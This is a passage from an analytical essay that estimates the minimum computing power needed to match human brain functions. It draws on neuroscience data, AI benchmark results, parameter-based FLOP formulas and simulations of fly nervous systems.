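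Critics have mainly disputed what the figure of 10 bits covers. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that it measures only how quickly a person settles the outcome of a task, which includes which key they press but not how hard they press it. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. In Xie and Alanwar's summary, the two argue that controlling movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of the information. Xie and Alanwar use the figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice.

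Zheng and Meister did include movement. In one set of experiments, people moved their forearms quickly between small targets and achieved 10 to 12 bits per second. But that figure measures only how precisely people hit the targets, not the continual adjustments that keep an arm steady and a body upright. This objection matters because movement is an ancient ability that involves the neuron-rich cerebellum, which makes it one of the most likely places to find a task of Christiano's kind. The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore least informative about the tasks most likely to set the minimum computing power.

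### What a decisive experiment would measure

Testing Christiano's claim would require a task that people do directly, such as seeing or moving, and on which more computation improves results. The experiment would have to compare the number of operations the brain uses with the number the best program needs to reach the same accuracy, in the same time and over the same range of inputs. Existing experiments usually measure only accuracy.

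An experiment could make a task need more computation without making the stimulus noisier. People could learn to recognise 10 patterns, then 1,000, then 100,000, all equally clear. The ideal observer would have to be given the same list, because a longer list allows more confusions and would otherwise count against people. If people's efficiency stayed at 50 per cent and they answered just as quickly, their brains would have to be comparing the picture with a great many possibilities at once, or using an equally effective shortcut. If their efficiency collapsed, the number of patterns at which it did would give some indication of how much useful computation the brain can do in a glance.

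Researchers could estimate how much of the brain the task occupies by adding a second, unrelated task. If people can do both at full speed, the first leaves at least enough capacity for the second. If one task interferes with the other, the result is harder to interpret, because both can depend on the same small part of the brain while most of the rest is idle. Recording from many regions would help, particularly if researchers also temporarily disabled regions to test whether the task depends on them.

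The best possible program is the hardest part to measure. A program that matched people on a task with a millionth of the brain's operations would refute, for that task, the claim that the brain is close to maximally efficient. If every known program needed about as many operations as the brain, the claim would become more plausible, but someone might still find a better program. Confirming the claim would take a mathematical proof that no program needs fewer operations, and an agreed count of the brain's operations.

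## What artificial systems need for the same tasks

A program that already does a human task gives more direct evidence than the brain can about the minimum computing power the task needs. If the program matches people while using X FLOP/s, the minimum for that task is at most X, regardless of what neurons compute. To match people, the program has to meet the same standard in the same time and over the same range of inputs, so a good score on a narrow set of test questions isn't enough.

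An AI model's failure at a task doesn't show how much computing power the task needs, because better software may exist. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes a test of counting the connected components in a picture, meaning the groups of parts that join up. Three people averaged 4.7 correct answers out of five. Of six leading AI models, four got none right and two got one. Yet if the parts are clearly drawn, a textbook program can count the components by visiting each point of the picture a few times, which takes about 10^7 operations for a picture of a million points. The models probably used far more computation than that, but failed because they lacked a suitable method.

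Even if programs can do many of the brain's tasks, the computing power they use doesn't give an upper limit on what is needed to match the whole brain, because the minimum depends on the most demanding task, which may be one that no program can do yet.

### Image classifiers and the share of the brain

In 2020 artificial systems matched people on only a few tasks, so Carlsmith tried to extrapolate to the whole brain from one of them, using networks that classify photographs. He had already done the same with the retina.

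EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The right label is among its five best guesses about 95 per cent of the time, which is roughly human level on that test. It uses 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping up with them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then calculated

whole-brain estimate = 10^10 FLOP/s × allowance for the network's shortcomings / share of the brain it replaces.

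He put the visual cortex at 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons and tried three sets of assumptions:

| Case | Share of visual cortex replaced | Share of brain replaced | Allowance | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1–1% | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01–0.1% | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The allowance of 10 covers the eye's finer resolution, since the network takes in about 150,000 numbers per picture and the optic nerve has a million fibres. The allowance of 100 is for a much larger network that handles unfamiliar photographs better. Carlsmith admitted that he more or less made up the last factor of ten.

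The share is the weakest part of the calculation. To guide his estimate, Carlsmith looked at how well image classifiers predict the activity of real neurons. Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded 307 neurons in the first visual area of monkeys. The picture shown accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variation in spiking in only about half of the neurons, and in that half it accounted for about 28 per cent on average. Features from an image classifier explained about half of that 28 per cent. Multiplying the three figures (0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5) gives 7 per cent of the activity in the area.

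But a network can predict some of a neuron's activity without performing the neuron's function. In mice, the same neurons that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements, and the visual cortex fills in missing parts of a moving scene, which a simple classifier doesn't do. Carlsmith worried that asking what fraction of the visual cortex's work a classifier does might be like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even a millionth may not be a cautious estimate, because there may be no true fraction to estimate.

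An error in the share changes the estimate by the same factor, so a share ten times smaller gives an estimate ten times higher. The estimate also depends on the choice of network. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in a picture, uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as the classifier. Carlsmith took the comparison between networks and the brain as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s was not much too low, which seems about right.

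The technologist Eric Drexler made similar estimates in 2019 and got lower figures, partly because he assumed that the tasks use a larger share of the brain. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to recognise one person's speech. If this task uses at least 0.1 per cent of the brain, matching the whole brain takes at most 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence a second. If translation uses 1 per cent of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 FLOP/s.

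Even without estimates of the share of the brain used for each task, these systems set upper limits on the minimum computing power their own tasks need: 10^9 FLOP/s for transcribing speech, 10^10 for labelling photographs and 10^11 for translating, each at the quality the system reached. Extending these limits to the rest of the brain requires assuming that its other work takes about as much computation per neuron, and no working program provides evidence for that assumption.

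### Two operations per parameter

Language models need much less extrapolation, because a single model does a large part of the work that people do at a desk. A model of this kind handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token that it reads or writes, every active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with N active parameters that processes r tokens per second therefore needs about

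2 × N × r FLOP/s.

A language model with 10^11 active parameters running at 10 tokens per second needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a fifth of the low end of Carlsmith's range. Ten tokens are about seven English words, so this is faster than most people talk or read.

Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the active ones, for any one token. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) released by Moonshot AI in January 2026, has about 10^12 parameters in total and 3.2 × 10^10 active ones. At 10 tokens per second it needs 6.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Mistral's Large 4, whose weights came out in October 2026, also has about 10^12 parameters. Even if it used all of them for every token, it would need only 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s at the same speed. Designs like Kimi's let a model store more without doing more arithmetic per token, which suggests that broad knowledge needs a lot of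 memory but not necessarily a lot of arithmetic.

The formula omits the operations a standard model uses to compare each new token with every earlier one, which increase with the length of the text. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide, and the comparisons take about four operations per layer, per unit of width, per earlier token. With 2,000 earlier tokens this comes to 10^10 operations, a small addition to the 3.5 × 10^11 from the parameters. With 100,000 it would be 4.7 × 10^11, more than the parameters require. Newer designs reduce the number of these operations, but the formula can still be a few times too low when a model works through long documents.

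Developers don't publish parameter counts for their most capable models, but prices give a rough upper limit on the computation they use per token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose that Anthropic doesn't sell at a loss, and that chips delivering 10^15 FLOP/s cost it at least $1 an hour. Then $8 pays for at most eight hours, or about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, per million tokens. That is 3 × 10^13 FLOP per token, or 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 10 tokens per second. The true figure is probably well below this, since the price also has to cover idle hardware, staff and profit.

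### Long reasoning and teams of agents

Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and many copies may work on one problem. To compare this with a person, the right figure is the total number of operations divided by the time the person would take. The following examples all use a model with 10^11 active parameters, and their token counts are invented:

| Task | Tokens processed | Time a person takes | FLOP/s needed |
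|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a conversation | 10 per second | the same | 2 × 10^12 |
| Count the mugs in a photograph, after long reasoning | 5,000 | 5 seconds | 2 × 10^14 |
| A day's programming, one agent | 10^7 | 8 hours | 7 × 10^13 |
| A day's programming, 100 agents | 10^9 | 8 hours | 7 × 10^15 |

Long reasoning raises the computing speed needed to match people mainly on tasks that people do quickly. Someone counts a few mugs in seconds, so a model that reasons at length about them needs a fast machine to keep up. Tasks that take people longer allow more time for computation. In testing, Fable 5.2 and its twin Mythos 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning that they rewrote it in a form a computer can check, in 30 hours. If this took 1,000 copies of a model with 10^12 active parameters, each processing 100 tokens per second, the total would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If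 one mathematician would need ten years for the job, a machine could do the same computation in that time at only 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

The time a system takes to complete a task is a poor guide to how much computation it uses. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer programs, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. These times include waiting for web pages, and they depend on chip speed as well as the number of operations. Nobody outside OpenAI can convert the minutes to FLOP without knowing the models' size and how many tokens they processed.

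### How close the systems come to people

These figures are upper limits only for tasks on which the models match people. They now often do so on tests with clear right answers, including some that researchers designed to be hard for machines. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar puzzle games, and 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The claim that people beat every model is now crossed out on the website of SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems on which nine people averaged 83.7 per cent.

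The models do less well on whole pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best model therefore still provided no existence proof that AI can match professionals on the other roughly three-fifths of projects.

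The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant background, use tools and meet the same standard as a human employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the best two models averaged 65 per cent of the marks. A month later Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models reached the employee standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the main findings.

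Both results describe the best software of late 2026. Better software might do more of the tasks with the same computing power, so the results can only underestimate what that computing power is enough for. Anyone who concluded from the 2.5 per cent result on the Remote Labor Index that AI companies lacked the computing power for freelance work would have had to withdraw that conclusion for a great many projects within 13 months.

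### Seeing, and the tasks still unmatched

Models can also be inconsistent on very simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. The stricter score is more relevant to the minimum computing power, because a machine has to do each task over a whole range of inputs. People are not perfectly consistent either, so a fair comparison would score them the same way.

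Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers on the exam by Kelly and colleagues. They built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once, so the percentage doesn't measure how often models fail at visual perception in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using 2,876 visual questions chosen because they are easy for people. On its counting questions, the models' accuracy ranged from 4.6 to 27.5 per cent.

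The largest gap between people and models is on tasks that require someone to keep looking at a picture, such as scanning all of it or following a path. On the 85 questions of *An Exam for Active Observers*, three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, scored 10.6 per cent. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 per cent, although it was far better at reasoning and programming. The exam dates from July 2026 and did not include the GPT-6 models or Fable 5.2, so the gap may already be smaller. Different models also tended to succeed on different questions. One model's success is enough to show that an artificial system can do a task, so the six together matched people on more questions than the best model's score indicates.

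Using more computation for reasoning doesn't seem to fix these errors. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. One likely explanation is that models convert a picture into tokens before they start to reason, and reasoning can't recover details lost in the conversion. If so, the model needs to look again at the right part of the picture, which might take very little computation.

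Even so, seeing is one of the better candidates for the task that sets the minimum, because it never stops. If a model with 10^11 active parameters turned each picture into 1,000 tokens and looked at ten pictures a second, it would need

2 × 10^11 × 1,000 × 10 = 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s,

a thousand times what the same model needs for conversation. A specialized network can do part of the job with much less. EfficientDet-D7 could locate objects in ten pictures a second with 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, but it would not understand what was going on. How much computation full human vision needs within this gap of nearly a thousandfold, or below it, is unknown, and no system that matches people yet exists to narrow it.

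Controlling a body also requires fast responses, because a falling person has a fraction of a second to regain their balance. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged the model almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but his definition deliberately excluded the physical world and dealings with other people. Movement may not require much computation. A controller with 10^10 active parameters that processed 50 tokens a second would need 10^12 FLOP/s. But nobody has shown that a controller of that size can thread a needle, carry a child downstairs and play the violin as well as people can.

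Artificial systems have also not matched humans on some of Epoch's tasks, but slow tasks like these are less likely to determine the minimum computing power. A machine with 10^14 FLOP/s performs about 2.6 × 10^20 operations in a month, enough for a model with 10^11 active parameters to process 1.3 billion tokens. If a good method for research exists at that scale, a month gives it plenty of time. This argument is weakest on learning, because a new employee improves for years, while current models learn mostly during training, before they start a job.

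Learning on the job would count towards the minimum, but it could take little computing power. Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 to run it and 4 to work out and apply the corrections. If a model with 10^11 parameters learned from 10^8 tokens of experience over a year, one pass through them would take 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or an average of about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. If it needed 1,000 passes to learn what a person learns from one, it would take 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about the same as continuous seeing.

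### How fast the cost falls

Demonstrating that a machine can do a task also takes less computation over time. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need about a sixth as much training computation to reproduce last year's level of ability.

That statement is about training, which the minimum excludes, and the computation needed to run a model can fall at a different rate. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model learns from. With 10^11 parameters and 10^13 tokens, this is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Running the finished model continuously for 30 years at 10 tokens per second would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so training takes roughly 3,000 times as much computation.

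If developers used a sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency to shrink the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D) by the same factor, each would fall by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. The compute needed to run the model would then fall 2.4-fold a year, not sixfold. Developers can reduce it further by training a smaller model for longer.

According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Two years later Microsoft's Phi-3-mini passed the same threshold with 3.8 billion. At 10 tokens per second, PaLM needs about 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s and Phi-3-mini 7.6 × 10^10, a 142-fold reduction. Training compute fell only about 34-fold, or nearly sixfold a year, because Phi-3-mini was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and PaLM on 780 billion.

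This overstates the saving somewhat. Phi-3-mini was trained partly on text written by other models, and the total leaves out the computation used to produce that text. A small model also stores fewer facts, and equal scores on a multiple-choice exam don't mean equal ability at everything else. The computation needed to classify images fell more slowly over an earlier period. EfficientNet-B2, from 2019, is slightly more accurate than ResNet-152, from 2015, and uses about a tenth as much computation per picture, a fall of less than twofold a year. The computation needed for champion-level chess has also fallen, but the rate varies a great deal between tasks.

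The fall can't continue indefinitely, though none of these records shows an obvious limit. Suppose a system that matched people on a task involving sight needed 10^14 FLOP/s. If the computing power needed to run it fell sixfold a year, it would reach 10^7 FLOP/s after nine years, which is about what it takes just to read the signals from one eye. At 2.4-fold a year, that would take about 18 years. The trend would have to slow before reaching that level for any task in which all of those signals matter.

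Such a trend can end, as it has for sorting. Merge sort, invented in 1945, comes so close to the proved minimum number of comparisons that almost nothing has been left to gain since. No comparable proof exists for language, vision or movement, so if progress on one of them stopped, the software might be near its limit, or researchers might only have run out of ideas for a while.

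## Building a range for the minimum, and the evidence that would narrow it

No program yet does everything a brain can, and no proof gives a useful floor for any demanding human task, so a range for the minimum has to come from rougher evidence. One method is to take an estimate of how much computing power is enough, list the ways it could be too high or too low, and combine the corrections. Carlsmith's median guess for running one particular type of brain model, about 10^15 FLOP/s, provides a starting point. For the minimum itself, he gave only the broad odds mentioned earlier, because more specific ones would require answering further questions. But he found the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones.

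### Adjusting 10^15 FLOP/s

The corrections multiply, so it is easier to write them as powers of ten and add the exponents. A correction of −2 means a hundredth as much computing power, and +1 means ten times as much. With mid-range values of 10^14 spikes through synapses per second and 10 FLOP for each, the usual count gives 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Correction | Range, in powers of ten | Middle | Basis |
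|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses per second (10^13 to 10^15) | −1 to +1 | 0 | Measured, loosely |
| FLOP per spike (1 to 100) | −1 to +1 | 0 | Judged |
| Extra work in dendrites and between spikes | 0 to +2 | +1 | Judged, from simulated cells |
| Many neurons standing for one number | −2 to 0 | −1 | Judged; the evidence conflicts |
| Brain's method against the best program, on the task that sets the minimum | −4 to 0 | −2 | Judged |
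| Share of the brain that this task uses | −1 to 0 | −0.5 | Judged, but partly measurable |

Most of these ranges are guesses, and readers can substitute their own. The +2 for dendrites falls slightly short of the 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s implied by the smallest network that imitates a cortical cell. The −4 allows the brain's method to be much worse than Christiano's factor of 10 to 100 implies, though still better than its method for chess.

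The middle values add up to −2.5, which puts the middle estimate at 10^12.5, or about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The spread around it depends on how the corrections go together. If every correction took its lowest value, the minimum would be 10^6 FLOP/s, less than it takes to read the signals from one eye. If every correction took its highest, the minimum would be 10^19. Independent corrections would rarely all fall at the same end. The usual rule for independent errors is to square half the width of each range, add the squares and take the root:

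√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² + 0.5²) = √8.25 ≈ 2.9.

That gives a range of 10^9.6 to 10^15.4, or roughly 4 × 10^9 to 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

The corrections are not independent, however. If dendrites do a lot of extra calculation that a good program could skip, the brain's own count and its excess over the best program both rise by the same factor, so the minimum doesn't change. Someone who raised the count a hundredfold but left the excess alone would get a minimum a hundred times too high. If these two corrections have a correlation of −0.5, the sum under the root becomes 8.25 − 2 = 6.25, so the spread falls to 2.5 and the range becomes 10^10 to 10^15.

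Another correlation works in the opposite direction. Unreliable neurons might force the brain both to duplicate its work and to use inefficient methods. If the corrections for duplication and inefficient methods had a correlation of 0.5 and the others were independent, the spread would grow to 3.2. These two corrections could also count the same neurons twice. If a hundred noisy neurons are already counted as one number, they can't be counted again as part of the method's inefficiency.

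The last two rows are connected too, because the minimum depends on whichever task has the best combination of efficiency and share of the brain. The brain does so many tasks that at least one is probably both more efficient than a typical task and uses a larger share of the brain, so the corrections should be smaller than ones based on an average over all tasks.

### How the floor weakens

By the earlier formula, Christiano's claim implies a lower bound of sB/k for the range, where B is the brain's computing power, s is the share of it that a task uses, and k is how many times more computing power the brain uses than the best method. Open Philanthropy's notes give 10 to 100 for k, and the table also includes lower and higher values.

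| Share and excess | B = 10^13 | B = 10^15 | B = 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, k = 1 | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |
| s = 0.1, k = 100 | 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^14 |
| s = 0.1, k = 10^4 | 10^8 | 10^10 | 10^12 |
| s = 0.01, k = 10^6 | 10^5 | 10^7 | 10^9 |

For any value of B, the floor is 10^8 times lower in the bottom row than in the top row. Two entries in the bottom row are no higher than the 10^7 operations per second needed to read one eye's signals, so they don't raise the floor.

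Overcounting B raises the floor by the same factor. Suppose an analyst takes B to be 10^17 when the brain's algorithm really uses 10^13. With s = 0.1 and k = 100, the floor comes out at 10^14 FLOP/s, ten times the computing power of the whole brain, when it should be 10^10. Counting a V100's transistors overstates the chip's arithmetic about 200,000 times. If the usual count of 10^15 for the brain were too high by the same factor, the floor with the same s and k would drop from 10^12 to 5 × 10^6 FLOP/s.

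### Memory and bandwidth

Other lower bounds come from what a person remembers and perceives. In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research (not the physicist Rolf Landauer), reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took tests minutes to days later. Many of the experiments allowed for guessing by also testing people who had never seen or heard the material. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) reports that people retained very nearly 2 bits per second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime that comes to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

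The brain appears to have room for far more information than Landauer's figure. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked in rat brain tissue for places where one axon meets the same dendrite twice, since two such synapses have had the same history of signals. In the 17 pairs they found, the two synapses were almost the same size, although synapses in general varied 60-fold. From the small differences within pairs, they estimated that a synapse can take at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits. For 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the total is about 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 bits, at least several hundred thousand times Landauer's figure.

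Part of the gap exists because Landauer didn't measure working memory or skills such as riding a bicycle. On the other hand, his lifetime figure is based on the assumption that people permanently keep what they still remember after a few days. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains that counting a synapse's possible states gives only an upper bound on its storage, and that a network may be able to retrieve much less through its spikes. So 10^9 bits is a reasonable rough floor for a machine's memory, while the synaptic figure measures the space available.

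Neither memory figure sets much of a lower bound on the number of operations. Finding one entry in a sorted list of a billion takes about 30 comparisons. By contrast, a standard neural network uses every parameter for every token. If each parameter held 4 bits, a network storing 10^9 bits would have 2.5 × 10^8 parameters, and running it at ten tokens per second would take 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s. At the same speed, a network storing 5 × 10^14 bits would need 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. But models such as Kimi K2.5 use only a minority of their parameters for each token, so a large memory doesn't necessarily require much arithmetic.

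Sensory input requires only modest bandwidth. Zheng and Meister estimate that two optic nerves carry up to about 2 × 10^8 bits (25 megabytes) per second, and a gaming card can read data from its own memory 40,000 times as fast. Much more data moves within the brain. Christiano estimates that nearby neurons exchange 10^11 bytes per second. That figure applies to any machine that simulates the brain, but a program that works differently might move less data.

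Memory already limits simulations more than arithmetic does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, one of Nvidia's AI chips, can do that much arithmetic but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so it would take four to seven of them to hold the model.

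### Why the minimum needs a memory limit

A minimum in FLOP/s is meaningful only if memory is limited, because a machine with enough memory could look up every answer instead of computing it. A lookup table for vision would be too large to build. If each of the million fibres in one optic nerve is either on or off, a single snapshot has 2^1,000,000 possible values, a number with about 300,000 digits. A machine with 10^15 bytes, about as much memory as the brain by the higher estimate, could hold one-byte answers for inputs of at most about 50 bits.

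Even a small lookup table can distort the operation count. A table with 65,536 entries can hold every product of two 8-bit numbers, so a program could replace every multiplication in an 8-bit neural network with a lookup. This would halve the network's FLOPs without reducing its work. A sensible definition of the minimum has to fix the amount of memory and count each read from memory as an operation.

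Even then, the minimum is a curve, because the computation required depends on how much memory is available. To invent some figures, the best program might need 10^13 FLOP/s with a terabyte of memory but 10^11 with a thousand terabytes. Christiano suggested a similar trade-off between computation and communication. If extra computation becomes less and less useful while communication stays fixed, a machine that moves more data than the brain could match it with less computation. Anyone who gives a single figure for the minimum is therefore assuming particular amounts of memory and communication, usually without stating them.

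### The parameter that separates the views

Each view of the minimum combines a value for B with a value for k/s, which is how far B exceeds the minimum. The table assumes a B of 10^15 unless a view implies a different value.

| View | B, in FLOP/s | Excess of B over the minimum | Minimum, in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based figures are only ceilings | 10^15 | Unknown | 10^7 to 10^15 |
| Brain near-optimal on some task (Christiano) | 10^15 | 1 to 1,000 | 10^12 to 10^15 |
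| Far less would do (Byrnes) | 10^13 to 10^14 | About 100 | 10^11 to 10^12 |
| Far less would do (Yudkowsky's 1995 computer) | 10^15 | About 7 million | About 10^8 |
| Hardware near its physical limits (Cannell) | Not much above 10^15 | Physics doesn't say | 10^7 to 10^15 |
| Complex neurons, and near-optimal on some task | 2 × 10^18 | 1 to 1,000 | 2 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^18 |

Apart from the last row, the views differ by a factor of 100 on B and by a factor of millions on the excess. Cannell's argument about energy mainly limits B. Complex neurons would raise B by a factor of 2,000, but they would raise the minimum only if the excess stayed small.

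The adjustment calculation supports the same conclusion. Learning the exact number of spikes through synapses would reduce the spread only from 2.9 to 2.7 powers of ten, while learning exactly how far the brain's method is from the best program would reduce it to 2.1. Neuroscientists know how to go about measuring the spike count, but nobody knows how to measure the distance from the best program directly.

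### Cutting down a working nervous system

The most promising experiment is to simulate a small nervous system that controls a body, then simplify the simulation until the behaviour fails. This requires a strict definition of failure. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* proposes that a simulated worm should react to a poke or a light as a real one would, and keep behaving like a worm over time instead of accumulating errors.

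No simulation meets that standard yet, but those of the fruit fly have improved quickly:

| Animal | Neurons | Recent simulation | Result | Rough arithmetic for the whole brain or nervous system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 136 neurons | Sensing and movement | Within reach of one graphics processor |
| Fruit fly | About 170,000, with nerve cord | 172,433 neurons in a simulated body | Navigates to odours | 10^10 operations per second |
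| Mouse | About 70 million | Whole cortex | Resting activity | 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Human | About 86 billion | 3.47 million neurons, for one cortical hemisphere | Shows that the model can run | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

The worm and human models come from a review, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026). The human model has about one neuron for every 2,300 in a real hemisphere. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* reports that the mouse simulation ran on the Fugaku supercomputer and included detail inside each cell. The simulated cortex was at rest, so the simulation did not test whether it could perform a task. The human figure for arithmetic multiplies the 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s that Zanichelli and colleagues allow for each mouse neuron by the 86 billion neurons listed in the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025).

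The fly is the best test so far. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect and by how many synapses. They used one of the simplest neuron models with its published settings and did no training. The network controlled a simulated fly, which found its way around obstacles to 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. The fly reached only 18 per cent when they shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, and 2 per cent when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses off.

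Very simple neurons are therefore enough for one real behaviour if they are wired correctly. But the test was lenient, because a fixed rule turned the activity of six groups of leg neurons into a gait, so the network never had to control individual muscles. In tests that didn't use the body, only 7 of 15 pathways with known functions passed the criteria that Minnick and colleagues had set in advance. In one failure, a command to jump didn't reach the jumping muscle's neuron because the map omits electrical synapses, and adding a connection by hand fixed it. An odour also activated 68 per cent of the cells in a region where a real fly uses 5 to 10 per cent, until the researchers weakened one class of synapse. Repairs like these take almost no extra arithmetic, which suggests that the model was limited more by missing information about the fly than by computing power.

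Updating simulated neurons takes little arithmetic. In *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026), a single low-cost chip running at 80 MHz simulates 166,700 fly neurons and 25.6 million connections in real time. It updates every neuron 10,000 times a second, using about seven arithmetic operations per update. That comes to 1.2 × 10^10 operations per second, not counting those needed to process spikes arriving at synapses. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need 6 × 10^15 operations per second, or a tenth of that if one update per millisecond were enough.

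To fit the model on the chip, Ye had to cut each neuron's state from 41 bits to 24. With a careful encoding, only 42 per cent of individual spikes matched the original, but overall activity was nearly the same and the network gave identical answers on all 10,000 images in a handwritten-digit test. A cruder 24-bit format suppressed 63 per cent of the spikes and changed 987 answers. Exact spike times therefore didn't matter for this task, but flies don't read digits, and a trained readout did part of the classification.

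In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) removed whole neurons from a model of 4,604 neurons that control a fly's front legs. They silenced interneurons (cells that connect other neurons) one at a time, and permanently removed each one if the walking rhythm continued without it. In 62 per cent of 1,024 attempts, this left the same three interneurons. In a second fly's connectome, the most common result was a circuit of four.

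Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, tested the smaller circuit, which has three interneurons and 148 neurons in total, including the input and motor neurons that have to stay. It kept its rhythm in all 32 fresh trials with random cell properties, and failed when any of the three interneurons was missing. The original model had more than 3,000 neurons between the brain's commands and the leg motor neurons, so going down to three looks like a thousandfold reduction.

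But the reduced circuit reportedly can't make the legs step faster when the command is stronger. The full model can, and Pugliese and colleagues confirmed the effect in headless flies. The neurons that matter also change with the task. When Mahdavi and colleagues varied only the task, their best circuits had 155 and 149 neurons and shared just 3 of 11 searchable neurons. A machine that does one task at a time needs only enough operations for the larger circuit, but it has to store both. In a model of the whole nervous system, the input and output neurons alone failed the task every time, and with 93 others added they succeeded only by a much looser standard.

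A convincing result would cover everything the animal does. If a simulated fly kept all of its behavior with a hundredth of the operations, and mammals are at least as redundant, the correction for redundancy would move from −1 to −2 and the middle estimate would fall from 3 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s. If no operations could be removed without losing some behavior, the estimate should rise by less than a factor of ten, because flies may have much less duplication to remove than people do. Some of a fly's commands run through a single cell on each side of the body.

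Behaviour alone is also easy to overinterpret. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked much like a fly, but they call it biologically meaningless. Although this is a warning for anyone trying to reproduce a fly's brain, it is useful evidence about the minimum, since any program that produces good enough walking counts, as long as the trained translator's operations are included in the total. A narrow range of inputs is a more serious problem. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined popular demonstrations that used a fly connectome and found that most of those with available code didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The one that played a rhythm game had trained on a single track and made little use of its vision.

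### Cheaper neurons, smaller models and new proofs

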